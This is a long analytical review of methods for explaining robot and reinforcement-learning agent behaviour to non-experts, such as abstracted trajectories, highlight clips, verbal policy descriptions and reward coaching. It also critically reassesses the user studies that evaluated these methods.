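Two frames count as neighbours if their values differ by no more than 0.5 and they are at most two frames apart. A group needs at least three frames. Frames 1, 2 and 3 are all neighbours, so they form group A. Frame 4 has no neighbours because its value differs too much from those on either side. Frame 9 has the same value as frame 2, but it comes seven frames later, so the second visit to the lift forms its own group.

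The medians of the three groups are 0.1, 5.0 and 0.1. The decoder turns them into pictures of the robot by the lift, in the storeroom and by the lift again, so 11 frames have become three. If the algorithm had ignored time, it would have merged the two visits to the lift, and the strip would not show that the robot came back.

### What the compression leaves out

Now suppose that in frame 4 a child ran into the corridor and the robot swerved. The strip would be the same, because one unusual frame can't form a group. Clustering by density favours states where the agent spends a lot of time, and most emergencies are short. By contrast, a HIGHLIGHTS summary would probably keep the swerve, provided the robot's Q-values showed that its choice mattered. Filming more frames per second would help, since the swerve might then fill enough frames to form its own group.

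Slow, steady movement causes the opposite problem. If the robot's value rises by 0.4 in every frame, each frame is a neighbour of the next, so the whole journey can form one group. The median would show the robot halfway along the corridor, but not where it came from or where it was going. Smaller distances would split the journey up, but they would also leave more frames outside every group.

The pictures are also reconstructions, so they may show something that never happened. If the vectors have two numbers and a group contains (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2), taking the median of each number gives (2, 2), which matches none of the three frames. The result will usually be close to a real frame because the members of a group are similar. A designer could avoid the problem by using the recorded frame nearest to the median, which would also show the ball if the decoder had left it out.

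As with clips, the viewer has to guess the reasons for what she sees, using only the order of the pictures and what she knows about the building. The approach therefore suits people like the pilots in the dissertation.

### The map and the slider

Takagi and colleagues built an interface that shows the pictures in a map and a slider. The map draws every agent's run as a chain of small pictures joined by curved lines, with dots that move along the lines to show the direction of time. A simulation of springs and forces arranges the pictures using the distances between their vectors, so similar states tend to be near each other. The slider shows the pictures of one run in a row from left to right, like a strip of film.

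When a user points at a picture in either view, an enlarged copy appears in the corner. Clicking the picture highlights the whole run on the map and loads that run into the slider. The user can keep one run highlighted to compare it with the others, or hide runs they have ruled out.

### The matching pilot

Nine people aged 22 to 45 tried the interface online in sessions of about 45 minutes. None had expertise in reinforcement learning, but all had a background in computer science. They first practised on animations of handwritten digits that slowly changed from one into another, such as a 0 that became a 4, then a 3, then a 2.

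The test used five Atari games: Breakout, Amidar, Q*bert, Space Invaders and Boxing. For each game, Takagi and colleagues took replays by six agents that another research group had trained with six different algorithms. Participants watched an animation and chose which of six runs it matched. The six runs appeared as complete animations in one condition and as abstracted trajectories on the map and slider in the other. Each participant did both conditions for every game, 10 questions in total, and the correct run for a game was different in each condition.

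Takagi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two conditions in any game. Ratings of confidence and difficulty didn't differ significantly either. Most participants nonetheless agreed that the interface was more useful for the task than just watching animations.

That preference came mainly from the slider, which participants used more than the map. They liked looking at snapshots without waiting for an animation to loop. About half found the map useful. One doubted that it would suit anybody who had never worked with data visualization. Another saw no purpose in it and hid the runs one by one while skimming their pictures. Others complained that the pictures overlapped and that lines were hard to follow with the mouse.

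The task may have put the map at a disadvantage, because matching one run to one animation means following a sequence, which a strip of film shows well. Some participants said the map helped them see which runs were alike, and that an isolated cluster made them wonder why it was so far from the rest. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the map would do better in tasks such as sorting agents by behaviour or counting how many reach similar states.

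### How far "comparable" goes

Takagi and colleagues describe accuracy in the two conditions as comparable and take this as a sign that the pictures keep the important information about the agents' behaviour. They also call the results preliminary because the sample was small, and this caution fits the evidence better than their favourable interpretation.

With nine answers per condition in each game, Fisher's exact test can detect only very large differences. If all nine people were right with the animations, the difference would be significant only if four or fewer were right with the pictures. Five would give a p-value of about 0.08. If 90% of people could do the task with animations and only 60% with pictures, a study of this size would find a significant difference in a given game only about one time in seven, even though that would be a serious loss of information.

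The tests also treat the answers in the two conditions as coming from different people, although the same nine people gave both. Someone who is good at spotting details will probably do well in both conditions. Comparing each person's score over five games in one condition with their score in the other would account for this and use all 45 answers per condition in one test. Even then, a non-significant result wouldn't show that the two conditions were equally good. For that, the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss they could accept and then show that the data rule out a larger one.

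The pilot also did not compare the method with a simpler one, like a strip of real frames taken at regular intervals, which needs no β-VAE or clustering. The strip would have many of the advantages that participants described, such as going through a run picture by picture at their own pace. If people did just as well with it, the benefit would come from the slider. One participant found the missing frames confusing at first and described having to make a "mental leap" from the clusters to the states of the game, so the algorithm's choice of frames may even have been worse than taking them at regular intervals. Takagi and colleagues suggest training the algorithm on summaries of videos, so that its choices come closer to those people would make.

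Compressing a run is meant to let people take it in faster and with less strain on their memory, so its main benefit may not be accuracy. Response time would have been an obvious measure, but the study measured only accuracy and ratings, and participants had as long as they liked for each question.

### Matching a clip and understanding a policy

Takagi and colleagues say the task measures how well people can generalize an agent's policy from each kind of display. But the animation apparently came from one of the six runs participants chose from, so they could find the answer by looking for a distinctive arrangement of bricks, without understanding what the agent was trying to do or would do next. In the condition with complete animations, they could look for an identical copy.

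People can also misjudge a policy after watching a run closely. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a survey in which 31 students watched videos of two agents playing Breakout. One agent was overfit, meaning that it relied on peculiarities of its training, in this case hint pixels in the image. The two looked almost the same on video, and 48% of the students thought the overfit agent had the more robust strategy, while 35% chose the other agent. After the students saw the videos again with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence the agent, 26% chose the overfit agent and 58% the other.

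Trajectory abstraction would not have helped these students, because it uses the same images as the videos. Two agents that look alike on screen will have strips that look alike too. A viewer might match every clip correctly and still trust an agent that would fail as soon as the hints disappeared.

Researchers could make the task harder by showing participants strips from several runs by each agent, then playing an animation of a new run by one of the agents. To pick the right agent, people would have to recognize a habit that carries over across runs, such as digging on the left. Predicting what an agent will do from a starting position they haven't seen would be harder still, and closer to what a co-worker needs.

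### A larger test of still summaries

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared still summaries with animations on many more people. The same team later used ordering diagrams to summarize what groups of robots do. Their 2022 study didn't test Takagi and colleagues' method, but it also bears on whether viewers learn as much from a still summary of a run as from an animation.

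Their method starts from a version of the policy graph that covers all the robots together. It measures each step by the same probability-based distance as Luss and colleagues, so the shortest route from start to finish is also the most probable run. It then keeps only the moments when a robot completes a task.

In one example, three robots have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. The graph has 63 states and 577 transitions, and the most probable run passes through eight states, but the chart has only three columns. The first shows a flying robot and a ground robot rescuing the victim, the second shows two ground robots removing the obstacle, and the third shows the flying robot putting out the fire.

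The study recruited 116 people through university mailing lists. Each answered two questions using charts and two others using an animation of the most probable run. They averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. They also rated the charts as more complete, but the ratings for understanding, satisfaction, trust and the other qualities did not differ significantly.

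The reported test has 462 degrees of freedom, as it would if all 464 answers were treated as coming from different people. But each person gave four answers, so the study provides weaker evidence than 464 independent answers would. The gap is wide enough that it would probably still appear in an analysis that accounted for this.

It's less clear what caused the gap. One question was which robots are needed to remove an obstacle, and the chart lists the robots that removed it, whereas someone watching the animation has to catch the right moment and notice which robots are there. The chart also names each task, while someone looking at a picture from a β-VAE has to work out what is happening. The result is good evidence that a short, labelled summary of a run works better than an animation for looking up facts about that run. We can't conclude much from it about pictures without labels, though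 it suggests that captions on the slider would be worth trying.

### Looking for habits across many runs

A strip of pictures shows only one run, which can be a poor guide to a policy. If the delivery robot met nobody on its way to the storeroom, the strip won't show how the robot behaves around people. A hundred strips would cover more situations, but comparing them by eye would be tedious.

Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, grouped pieces of many runs instead. They used Mountain Car, a standard test task in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill to its goal. It usually has to roll back up the opposite slope first to gain energy. They ran a trained policy from 100 starting combinations of position and speed and recorded 64 numbers from inside its neural network at each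 step. They compressed these to 13 and then used TRACLUS, an algorithm that cuts each run wherever it changes direction sharply and groups similar pieces across runs.

A group of this kind can represent a habit, such as pushing left while the car is still rolling right. Without the compression to 13 numbers, the algorithm found 17 groups, but some of them mixed several habits. With the compression, it found 42 groups, which were more uniform but needed two plots to show. As in the robot example, many pieces did not fit any group at first, so Remman and Lekkas assigned each of them to the group with the closest pieces.

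They then looked at the part of the task where the car has only just enough energy to reach the goal directly. A single wrong push there can send it back to the other hill. The groups showed that the policy behaved inconsistently in this region, and the researchers improved its performance by replacing its choices there with simple rules of their own. They could do this because they understood the physics of the task and could plot its state, which is just two numbers, on a page. For a robot with dozens of joint angles, they would need another map like the ones that Takagi and colleagues didn't want non-experts to have to read.

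*Explaining RL Decisions With Trajectories* uses the recorded runs an agent learned from instead of the runs it produces after training. The method turns these runs into vectors, groups them and estimates how sensitive a decision is to each group. If a delivery robot turns back at a staircase, for example, the method might trace this to a group of training runs that ended in falls. Unlike a strip of pictures, this gives the viewer a kind of reason for the decision, but she still has to work out what the runs in the group have in common.

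Pictures could make such groups easier to read. An engineer might use an algorithm to find behaviours that recur across hundreds of runs, then show each of the most frequent ones as a short strip of real frames with a count. A nurse could look through a dozen of these strips and recognize the one in which the robot cuts in front of a bed. A list ordered by frequency would put the encounter with the child in the corridor last, so rare behaviour would need its own place in the display.

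## Which questions each approach can answer

A worker who finds an inspection robot idle in front of an unchecked part wants to know what to do about it. In Hayes and Shah's example, the part is out of the robot's reach. This case is convenient for comparing the approaches because the right answer is short and the worker can act on it by moving the part.

Only two of the four approaches, a verbal description and an abstracted trajectory, would work on this robot. Programmers wrote its rules, so it has no reward function for a coach to use and no Q-values for choosing clips. Looking for states where the policy strongly prefers one action wouldn't help choose clips either, because a program with fixed rules always picks the same action in a given state. To compare all four approaches, suppose that engineers have trained a similar robot by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every part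 it inspects, and that a worker puts the parts on a bench in front of it.

### One idle robot, four answers

If the worker asks "Why didn't you inspect the part?", a robot with the right predicates can answer that it inspects parts within its reach and that this part is out of reach. Because the predicate is only true or false, she still won't know how far the arm extends, and she may push the part five centimetres forward with no effect. She also has to think of asking. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* describes a type of explanation better suited to this situation, which lets a person understand that a robot has stopped because it unexpectedly reached a wrong state.

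A coaching robot speaks without being asked, but it talks about the worker's actions. If she is about to put a part at the back of the bench, a robot using RARE could simulate what will follow and warn her that the part will go unchecked. None of the other approaches would help her before the fault occurs. But if a conveyor belt delivers the parts, she has made no mistake for RARE to correct. Even when she does make a mistake, she may, like the drone operator, be unaware of a fact about the machine (where the arm's reach ends) rather than a reward.

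A set of clips chosen by importance would probably leave the fault out. Suppose a part is out of reach, and the robot's Q-values are 47 for stretching towards it and 48 for waiting. The gap is only 1, because the robot can't inspect the part whatever it does. A moment when the arm could hit a clamp might have a gap of 40, so near-collisions would fill the summary. If a clip of the fault were included, the worker would see the robot make no attempt to reach a part. People who infer goals from behaviour, as machine teaching assumes they do, could conclude that checking distant parts isn't one of the robot's goals.

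An abstracted trajectory has a better chance of including the fault, because the robot stands still for a long time and the clustering favours states that last. The worker could compare pictures from a good run and a bad one and notice that the part is further away in the bad run, but she might also notice that the tray is a different colour. The pictures don't show that distance is the difference that matters, so she has to know already that a robot arm has a limited reach. Takagi and colleagues compare their approach to judging a driver's personality from short recordings. That comparison suits questions about an agent's habits better than questions about a fault.

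| Approach | What it needs | What it yields | What it explains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal description (Hayes and Shah) | Logged calls from annotated code, and predicates | A sentence about when the robot acts | The robot's behaviour |
| Reward coaching (Tabrez and colleagues) | The complete true reward function in named factors, a policy for each combination of factors, and the person's moves | A warning that names one factor | The person's mistake |
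| Chosen clips (Amir and Amir) | Q-values, and runs of the agent | A few clips of real behaviour | The robot's behaviour |
| Abstracted trajectory (Takagi and colleagues) | Recorded images only | A row of reconstructed pictures for each run | The robot's behaviour |

The last column differs from Takagi and colleagues' classification, which lists RARE under "justifying the action of an agent with reward", next to reward decomposition. Reward decomposition explains an agent's choices by splitting the reward it expects into its sources. RARE instead explains a human failure that the robot predicts. Their label could be defended because an interruption is also an action, and the warning gives the robot's reason for interrupting, but that reason concerns the block the person is about to place. An engineer who chose RARE from that list to explain why a robot had stopped would end up with a system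 that can't explain it.

### Who supplies the concepts

In both verbal approaches, designers supply the concepts. For a coaching robot, they must name reward factors as well as predicates. Tabrez and colleagues use Hayes and Shah's method of describing states, so a coaching robot has the same trouble with distinctions that the designers left out.

Designers may also choose concepts that mean nothing to the listener. A robot that plans its actions can explain them from its internal model of the task. However, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, warns that such explanations may be useless to a non-expert whose own model is very different. For example, "The target pose has no joint solution" could accurately describe the inspection fault but would not help the worker move the part.

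Pictures only partly avoid this problem. Takagi and colleagues chose them because they wanted an approach that requires less descriptive knowledge, and each viewer can apply her own concepts to them. She may think of "the back row" where an engineer thinks of a distance in centimetres. But the algorithm has already determined which images count as alike. If the encoder mostly records where the arm is, it will encode two frames with the arm at rest in the same way, even if the part is within reach in one and out of reach in the other. The explanation then loses that difference, so the viewer can't apply her concept to it. Takagi and colleagues recognize this mismatch and connect it to a long-standing discussion of how the spatial information that models learn differs from the concepts people learn.

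In both approaches, therefore, either a person or an encoder determines what counts as important. A list of predicates has the advantage of being readable. A maintenance worker could notice that the list contains nothing about reach and ask why, but she couldn't find the same gap in an encoder's weights.

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) suggests a way to give users some influence. Its robot stores its experiences using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. The system compares plans, retrieves the relevant knowledge as a narrative, and uses a language model to refine the wording. The paper notes that the system could learn from users' preferences which content to select. It might then give a maintenance worker distances and a visitor something simpler. These preferences wouldn't reveal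 a missing concept, though, because users can only judge the content they are offered.

### "Why not?" and "what if?"

When the worker asks why the robot didn't inspect a part, she is asking about an event that isn't in the log. To answer her, Hayes and Shah's system needs a similar state in which the robot did inspect a part, and there may be none, as with the corridor robot that never went left. A worker installing a new robot could easily have this problem, for instance if someone has bolted the robot down too far from the bench to inspect anything.

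Even when the log contains both kinds of case, it can point to the wrong condition, as with the lights in the corridor. If all the distant parts came in blue trays and all the near ones in grey trays, the robot might give tray colour, rather than distance, as its reason. The worker could expose the error in a few seconds by sliding a blue tray closer. The methods of Struckmeier and colleagues and of Elashkin and Grumberg run similar tests on a computer.

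Even knowing which action the policy will choose answers only part of the question, because the robot may fail at it. For example, a policy might choose to reach for a part 85 centimetres away with an arm that extends only 80. To predict that failure, the system needs a model of what the arm can do. RARE already uses a model of the task to simulate the person's future moves. A designer could simulate the robot's policy in the same way to answer "What will happen if I leave the part here?"

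Clips and pictures can't answer either kind of question by themselves. Captions with the Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS uses would show the worker that the robot predicted no gain from stretching, but not that distance was the reason.

Recordings of a robot's behaviour are a poor basis for promises about situations it hasn't encountered. People generalize from examples, so someone who has seen a robot stop for a chair, a trolley and a colleague will expect it to stop for a child. This would be a sensible inference about a human driver, who stops because she recognizes obstacles. But a learned policy may have stopped in all three cases because its sensor detected something at a certain height, and a small child may be below that height. The viewer can't find this out from the clips.

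### How each approach loses fidelity

An engineer can measure how often coarse predicates make a sentence wrong, because the log contains both the test results and the robot's actions. If a clamp blocked the arm in 12 of 100 cases where the part was close enough, the sentence "I inspect parts that are within my reach" matches what the robot did in the other 88. The worker can discover the same error when the robot leaves a nearby part unchecked.

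Coaching has to be right about the person as well as the task. A robot may correctly warn a worker that a part at the back will go unchecked, but misjudge why she put it there. She may have done so because the front of the bench was full. This differs from the error in SPEAR, where a partly false sentence can still give someone the right route. Comparing the warning with the robot's policy wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the robot's log doesn't record what she knows. She will recognize it immediately, however, and may pay less attention to the next warning.

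When people watch clips of a robot to learn how it behaves, errors come from which clips were chosen and from what viewers conclude. Measuring these errors requires asking viewers to predict what the robot will do in other situations.

The decoded median in an abstracted trajectory may also match no real frame, so in this case it could show an inspection that never happened. Suppose a group contains three frames, and the encoder describes each one with two numbers, the positions of the arm's tip and the part along the bench.

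| | Arm's tip (cm) | Part (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Frame 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Frame 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |

The tip is at least a centimetre from the part in every frame, but the decoded picture would show them touching. A worker might take the picture as proof that the robot had checked the part. Non-experts may be less likely to suspect this error than any of the others, because the picture looks like a camera recorded it. It is also the easiest of these errors to prevent, by showing real frames instead.

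### What people ask household robots

The worker's question about the idle robot is one of many that people might ask. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people recruited online, only four of whom had ever programmed a robot.

Each participant watched four or five short videos and read two texts, chosen at random from 15 videos and seven texts. The videos showed robots doing household jobs such as folding clothes or cooking. The texts listed what a robot had done while its owner was away, and a few included failures, such as a broken plate. After each video or text, participants wrote two questions about what they had seen and two about the robot's task and behaviour more generally. They were told to write questions that would require the robot to explain itself, and to avoid small talk about topics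 like the weather. They also rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer each question.

One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79%. The next table gives the number of questions in each category. Wachowiak and colleagues didn't match the categories to explanation methods, so the last column is inferred from how the four approaches work.

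| Category | Questions | Example | Approach that comes closest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Details of the task | 417 | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" | Abstracted trajectory, for visible actions |
| Abilities | 245 | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" | Clips, for skills they happen to show |
| Assessment of the work | 209 | "How easy did you find closing the cupboard?" | None |
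| Why | 190 | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | Verbal description |
| State of the surroundings | 157 | "What items do we have to make a meal?" | None |
| Time | 126 | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" | None |
| How the robot knew | 125 | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" | Verbal description, if it reveals the test behind a predicate |
| Mental state | 120 | "Did you enjoy the task?" | None |
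| Potential problems | 118 | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | Verbal description, if the log has such a case |
| How the robot decided | 106 | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" | Verbal description |
| Future actions | 83 | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" | Verbal description, for the next action |
| Technical details | 52 | "How do you see the objects around you?" | None |

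These counts add up to 1,948, which is 55 more than the number of questions. Wachowiak and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the comparison.

Policy explanations are best suited to the categories about reasons, decisions and potential problems, which contain only about a fifth of the questions. Many of the others are requests for plain facts. A robot can tell someone the cooking temperature without explaining its policy, if it kept a record of the temperature. Hayes and Shah's log could supply some of these facts, but their question templates cover when, why and under what conditions the robot acts, not what it did on a particular past occasion.

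Reward coaching doesn't appear in the last column because it answers a question the person hasn't asked. The closest questions in the dataset are a small group about whether the robot needs help. One participant asked whether there was anything to move out of the way so the robot could work more efficiently. The worker at the bench could usefully ask the same thing, but none of the four approaches has a template for it.

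Participants rated questions about potential problems as the most important, with an average of 4.01 after adjustment for differences between participants and between scenarios. Recorded behaviour is least able to answer these questions, since many concern events that haven't happened. Why-questions, which explanation research has studied most, averaged 3.58, a statistically significant difference from questions about potential problems. Only questions about mental states scored lower (3.53).

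This ranking doesn't show that a factory worker with an idle robot would care less about reasons. Most of the robots in the study were doing their jobs successfully, and only 26 of the why-questions were about a failure or something the robot couldn't do. Participants also rated only the questions they had thought of themselves, and even why-questions scored well above the middle of the scale.

People asked different questions depending on whether they read about the robot or watched videos of it. Questions about task details made up 36% of those prompted by texts but only 16% of those prompted by videos, presumably because viewers could see the details for themselves. The videos led to more questions about abilities and mental states. Showing people clips or pictures should therefore answer some questions about what the robot did, but prompt more about what else it can do.

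People with little experience of robots asked for facts more often than more experienced people did. Questions about details of the task made up 23.3% of those asked by the 76 least experienced participants and 15.7% of those asked by the other 24. Questions about the state of the surroundings made up 9.8% and 3.1%. The more experienced group asked relatively more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. Wachowiak and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences, and the more experienced group was small. Still, the pattern suggests that researchers who go by their own curiosity will overestimate how much non-experts want to hear about a policy.

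Only 28% of why-questions named an alternative, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" For the rest, the robot would have to infer what the person had expected. Hayes and Shah's method needs the expected action before it can search for states where the robot takes it. If someone asks the inspection robot "Why are you standing there?", the system has to infer that the person expected an inspection.

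No single approach covers the whole list, so a robot would need several sources of information and a way to choose between them. In *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026), the same research team attached different kinds of explanation, such as heatmaps and feedback from the navigation system, to individual steps of a robot's plan. A language model then picks the steps relevant to a question and combines the material attached to them. The team tested this offline on 180 questions about six plans. The choice of material matters because a language model without the right records may make up an answer, as Wachowiak and colleagues warn.

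A learned policy usually has no such steps, but the major states of an abstracted trajectory might substitute for them. Each state could then include a real frame, the answers to the predicates, and the Q-values of the actions the robot rejected. The worker could point to the picture of the idle arm and ask why it wasn't moving, and the system could identify which moment she meant.

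## Whether explanations help people who are not experts

When a worker learns that an inspection robot is idle because a part is out of reach, she may like the explanation, trust the robot more, become better at predicting what it will do with the next part, or get more parts inspected. Researchers have treated each of these outcomes as a sign that an explanation works, but an explanation can produce one of them without the others.

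It is easiest to measure whether people like an explanation, because this takes only a questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues, who developed a set of such questionnaires, hypothesized that good and satisfying explanations help people form good mental models. If so, researchers could skip the harder tests. However, some people liked a language model's explanations even though they could see that these didn't match the agent.

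In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), people rated a collaborative robot as more trustworthy when they could see its policy as a decision tree, but their ratings of workload and of how smoothly the team worked did not differ significantly. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* is a review that covers 20 papers on explanations. Explanations increased trust in several studies, but in others they added mental effort, slowed people down or left trust unchanged.

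More trust isn't always better. In Luebbers and colleagues' treasure-hunting study, participants did best with the drones they trusted least. People should rely on a robot when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and a study can only test both if the robot sometimes makes mistakes.

### A scout robot with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, ran an online study. Each participant went on three simulated missions to search eight buildings in a town. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal and sent the team back to the start. Putting the gear on and taking it off each took about 30 seconds.

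The robot planned its actions with a POMDP, the kind of model RARE uses to decide whether to speak, rather than using a policy learned by trial and error. Templates turned parts of this model into sentences. For example, the robot could report what its sensors had detected, or state the probability it assigned to its verdict, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

Half of the players had a robot that was always right, while the rest had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Each player's robot gave its verdict either alone or with one of three explanations: readings from its chemical sensor and camera, readings from those two and a microphone, or its level of confidence. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

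| Measure | Verdict alone | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Players' rating of their own understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |

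Explanations that gave three sensor readings or a confidence level each did significantly better than the other two conditions on every measure except the last, where no difference was significant. Two sensor readings didn't help because a player who suspected the camera was wrong still couldn't tell whether a gunman was inside. The microphone could pick up a hostile conversation when the camera missed the danger, and a low confidence level gave players a reason to wear the gear anyway.

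With the reliable robot, none of the explanations made a significant difference to players' trust, understanding, decisions or mission outcomes. Wang and colleagues suggest that these players never needed to question the robot and so may not have paid much attention to its reasons.

Players seem to have been better at choosing when to follow the faulty robot if they saw confidence levels than if they saw the verdict alone. Each decision was whether or not to wear the gear, so players who rejected wrong advice were always right. The percentage of decisions that were correct minus the percentage that followed the robot therefore shows how much more often players rejected wrong advice than accepted it. This difference was −2.3 percentage points with the verdict alone, meaning that players accepted wrong advice slightly more often than they rejected it, and +7.3 points with confidence levels.

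This calculation also helps interpret the trust scores. Players who saw confidence levels rated the robot's ability much higher, although its camera was just as bad. Since these players also seem to have been better at spotting bad advice, it's more likely that they valued being able to see when the robot was unsure than that the explanations had fooled them.

The players' ratings of their own understanding are harder to justify. Those who saw only the robot's confidence level couldn't tell how it reached its verdict, so they couldn't have known to tell a technician to check the camera. Yet they rated their understanding of the robot's decision-making about as highly as players who saw three sensor readings. Players also felt that they understood the reliable robot better than the faulty one (5.98 against 4.70 on average), so they may have judged their understanding partly by how often the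 robot was right. Wang and colleagues call the similar ratings from the two groups concerning, and they acknowledge that they never tested what players actually understood.

The study has two other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues added the two successful explanations in a second round of recruitment, after two sensor readings had made little difference in the first, so they did not randomly assign people across all the conditions at once. They also excluded 18 of their 220 recruits for incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations, so the people who remained in those groups may have been more diligent. Neither weakness is likely to account for a rise in successful missions from about half to nearly all.

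### Describing an agent and predicting its next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested understanding in two ways. Their paper, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, is the fuller account of the experiment with 124 people.

The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to choose which of several objects to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends. Its designers had split the reward into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts, and trained the agent to estimate a separate Q-value for each:

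Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c ranges over the six types. The reward bars showed these separate values for every available action. For example, attacking a large fort might be worth 150 for damage to the enemy and −60 for damage to friends, while attacking a small fort might be worth 80 and 0. The totals, 90 and 80, show which target the agent prefers, and the bars show what it is trading off.

The other explanation was a saliency map. The program altered one object at a time, such as by changing its health by 30% or turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the Q-value changed. Objects that changed the Q-value more appeared brighter on the map.

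For each of 14 decisions by the agent, participants predicted which object it would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did, along with the reward bars, the saliency maps, both or neither. Since the explanation came after the prediction, it could only help with later predictions. At the end, participants described the agent's method in writing.

The researchers scored these descriptions on four ideas, each worth 25%: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies but not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Participants could also earn a little extra credit for finer points. Two researchers scored a fifth of the answers independently and agreed on 90.2% of their judgements.

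People who saw both explanations did better than people who saw neither on one measure of their mental models, describing the agent. In some situations, though, they did worse than all three other groups on another measure, predicting the agent's next action. They also reported a disproportionately high mental load.

The scoring may partly explain this. Of the 124 participants, 97 were gamers, and someone who has played similar games could guess that the agent acts consistently, tries to score points and attacks enemies. A participant could get 75% from those guesses without knowing which of two enemy forts the agent would choose, which they would need to know to predict its behavior.

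The amount of material may also have been a problem. For every action, the program computed 35 saliency images: five for each of the six reward types and five for the total. Anderson and colleagues wanted the explanations to be accurate and complete, but they also cite the principle that explanations should not overwhelm people. These aims conflict when a person has eight minutes to study a decision and doesn't know which few images matter.

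### Passers-by in a university building

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested explanations in brief encounters with passers-by, a very different setting from Anderson and colleagues' two-hour laboratory sessions. They left a robot unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days, and it tried to start conversations.

The robot followed hand-written rules. It scored each person by multiplying its confidence that it had detected them by how engaged they seemed, based on their distance and gaze. It greeted the person with the highest score, or nobody in particular if no score was high enough. To explain a greeting, a program changed one variable at a time in a causal model of these rules and looked for the point at which the robot would have acted differently.

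People who walked up to the robot could take a short test on its tablet, which showed a photograph of the scene when the robot made its last decision. One group read only what the robot had decided, such as to try to get Person A to talk to it. Another group also read the reason, such as that Person A was looking at it. A third group read the reason and a counterfactual, which described whom the robot would have approached if Person A had been looking away. Everyone then predicted what the robot would do if another person, Bob, were also there.

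A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and "I don't know" scored 0. Love and colleagues excluded 23 people who had interacted with the robot before.

| What participants read | People | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | 30 | 0.06 |
| Decision and reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| Decision, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

There was one right answer and two wrong ones, so random guessing would average −0.33. All three groups did better than that, but none did well.

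Love and colleagues report that reasons significantly improved predictions and that adding counterfactuals cancelled the benefit. The published averages don't support either conclusion. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of about 0.9. An ordinary t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.47 for the effect of the reason and 0.39 for the effect of adding a counterfactual. The researchers used a regression, but the choice of test is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy. There may be an error in the printed averages or in the analysis. The results as published don't show whether even a simple reason helped.

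Their idea about how a counterfactual could do harm is still worth testing. If the robot says it would have approached Person C had C been more engaged, a listener may think it wanted to talk to C and settled for A, and so expect it to choose C next time. The extra sentence also gives people more to take in. Love and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which rule-based contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's predictions of a system's advice. These results matter for Hayes and Shah's method, which also answers "why didn't you" questions with a contrast.

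### Following a tree of unnamed numbers

Predicting an agent's action isn't always a test of understanding. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted decision trees to agents trained on video games, including Ms. Pac-Man. A neural network first reduces each screen to 16 numbers, and the tree chooses an action by comparing some of them with thresholds. In one example, feature 13 is 6.81, above the threshold of 0.81, so the reader goes right at the first branch. Feature 7 is 0.00, below 1.97, so she goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so she goes left again and reaches action 7.

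Nobody has worked out what these features represent. They might reflect the distance to a ghost, the number of pellets left or a mixture of several things. A language model turned the example into fluent prose, but the explanation could still only be that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs.

Qian and colleagues gave fifty people four questions each, asking which action the tree would take for given feature values. They measured accuracy, response time and trust in the tree on a five-point scale. Accuracy shows whether people can follow the tree, which is useful to know. It doesn't show whether they understand the agent, because anyone who can compare two numbers could answer all four questions correctly without knowing where the ghosts are.

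The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tree made people more accurate or more trusting than another explanation would. The published questions can't be answered using the published tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree starts by testing feature 13. The participants may have seen an earlier version.

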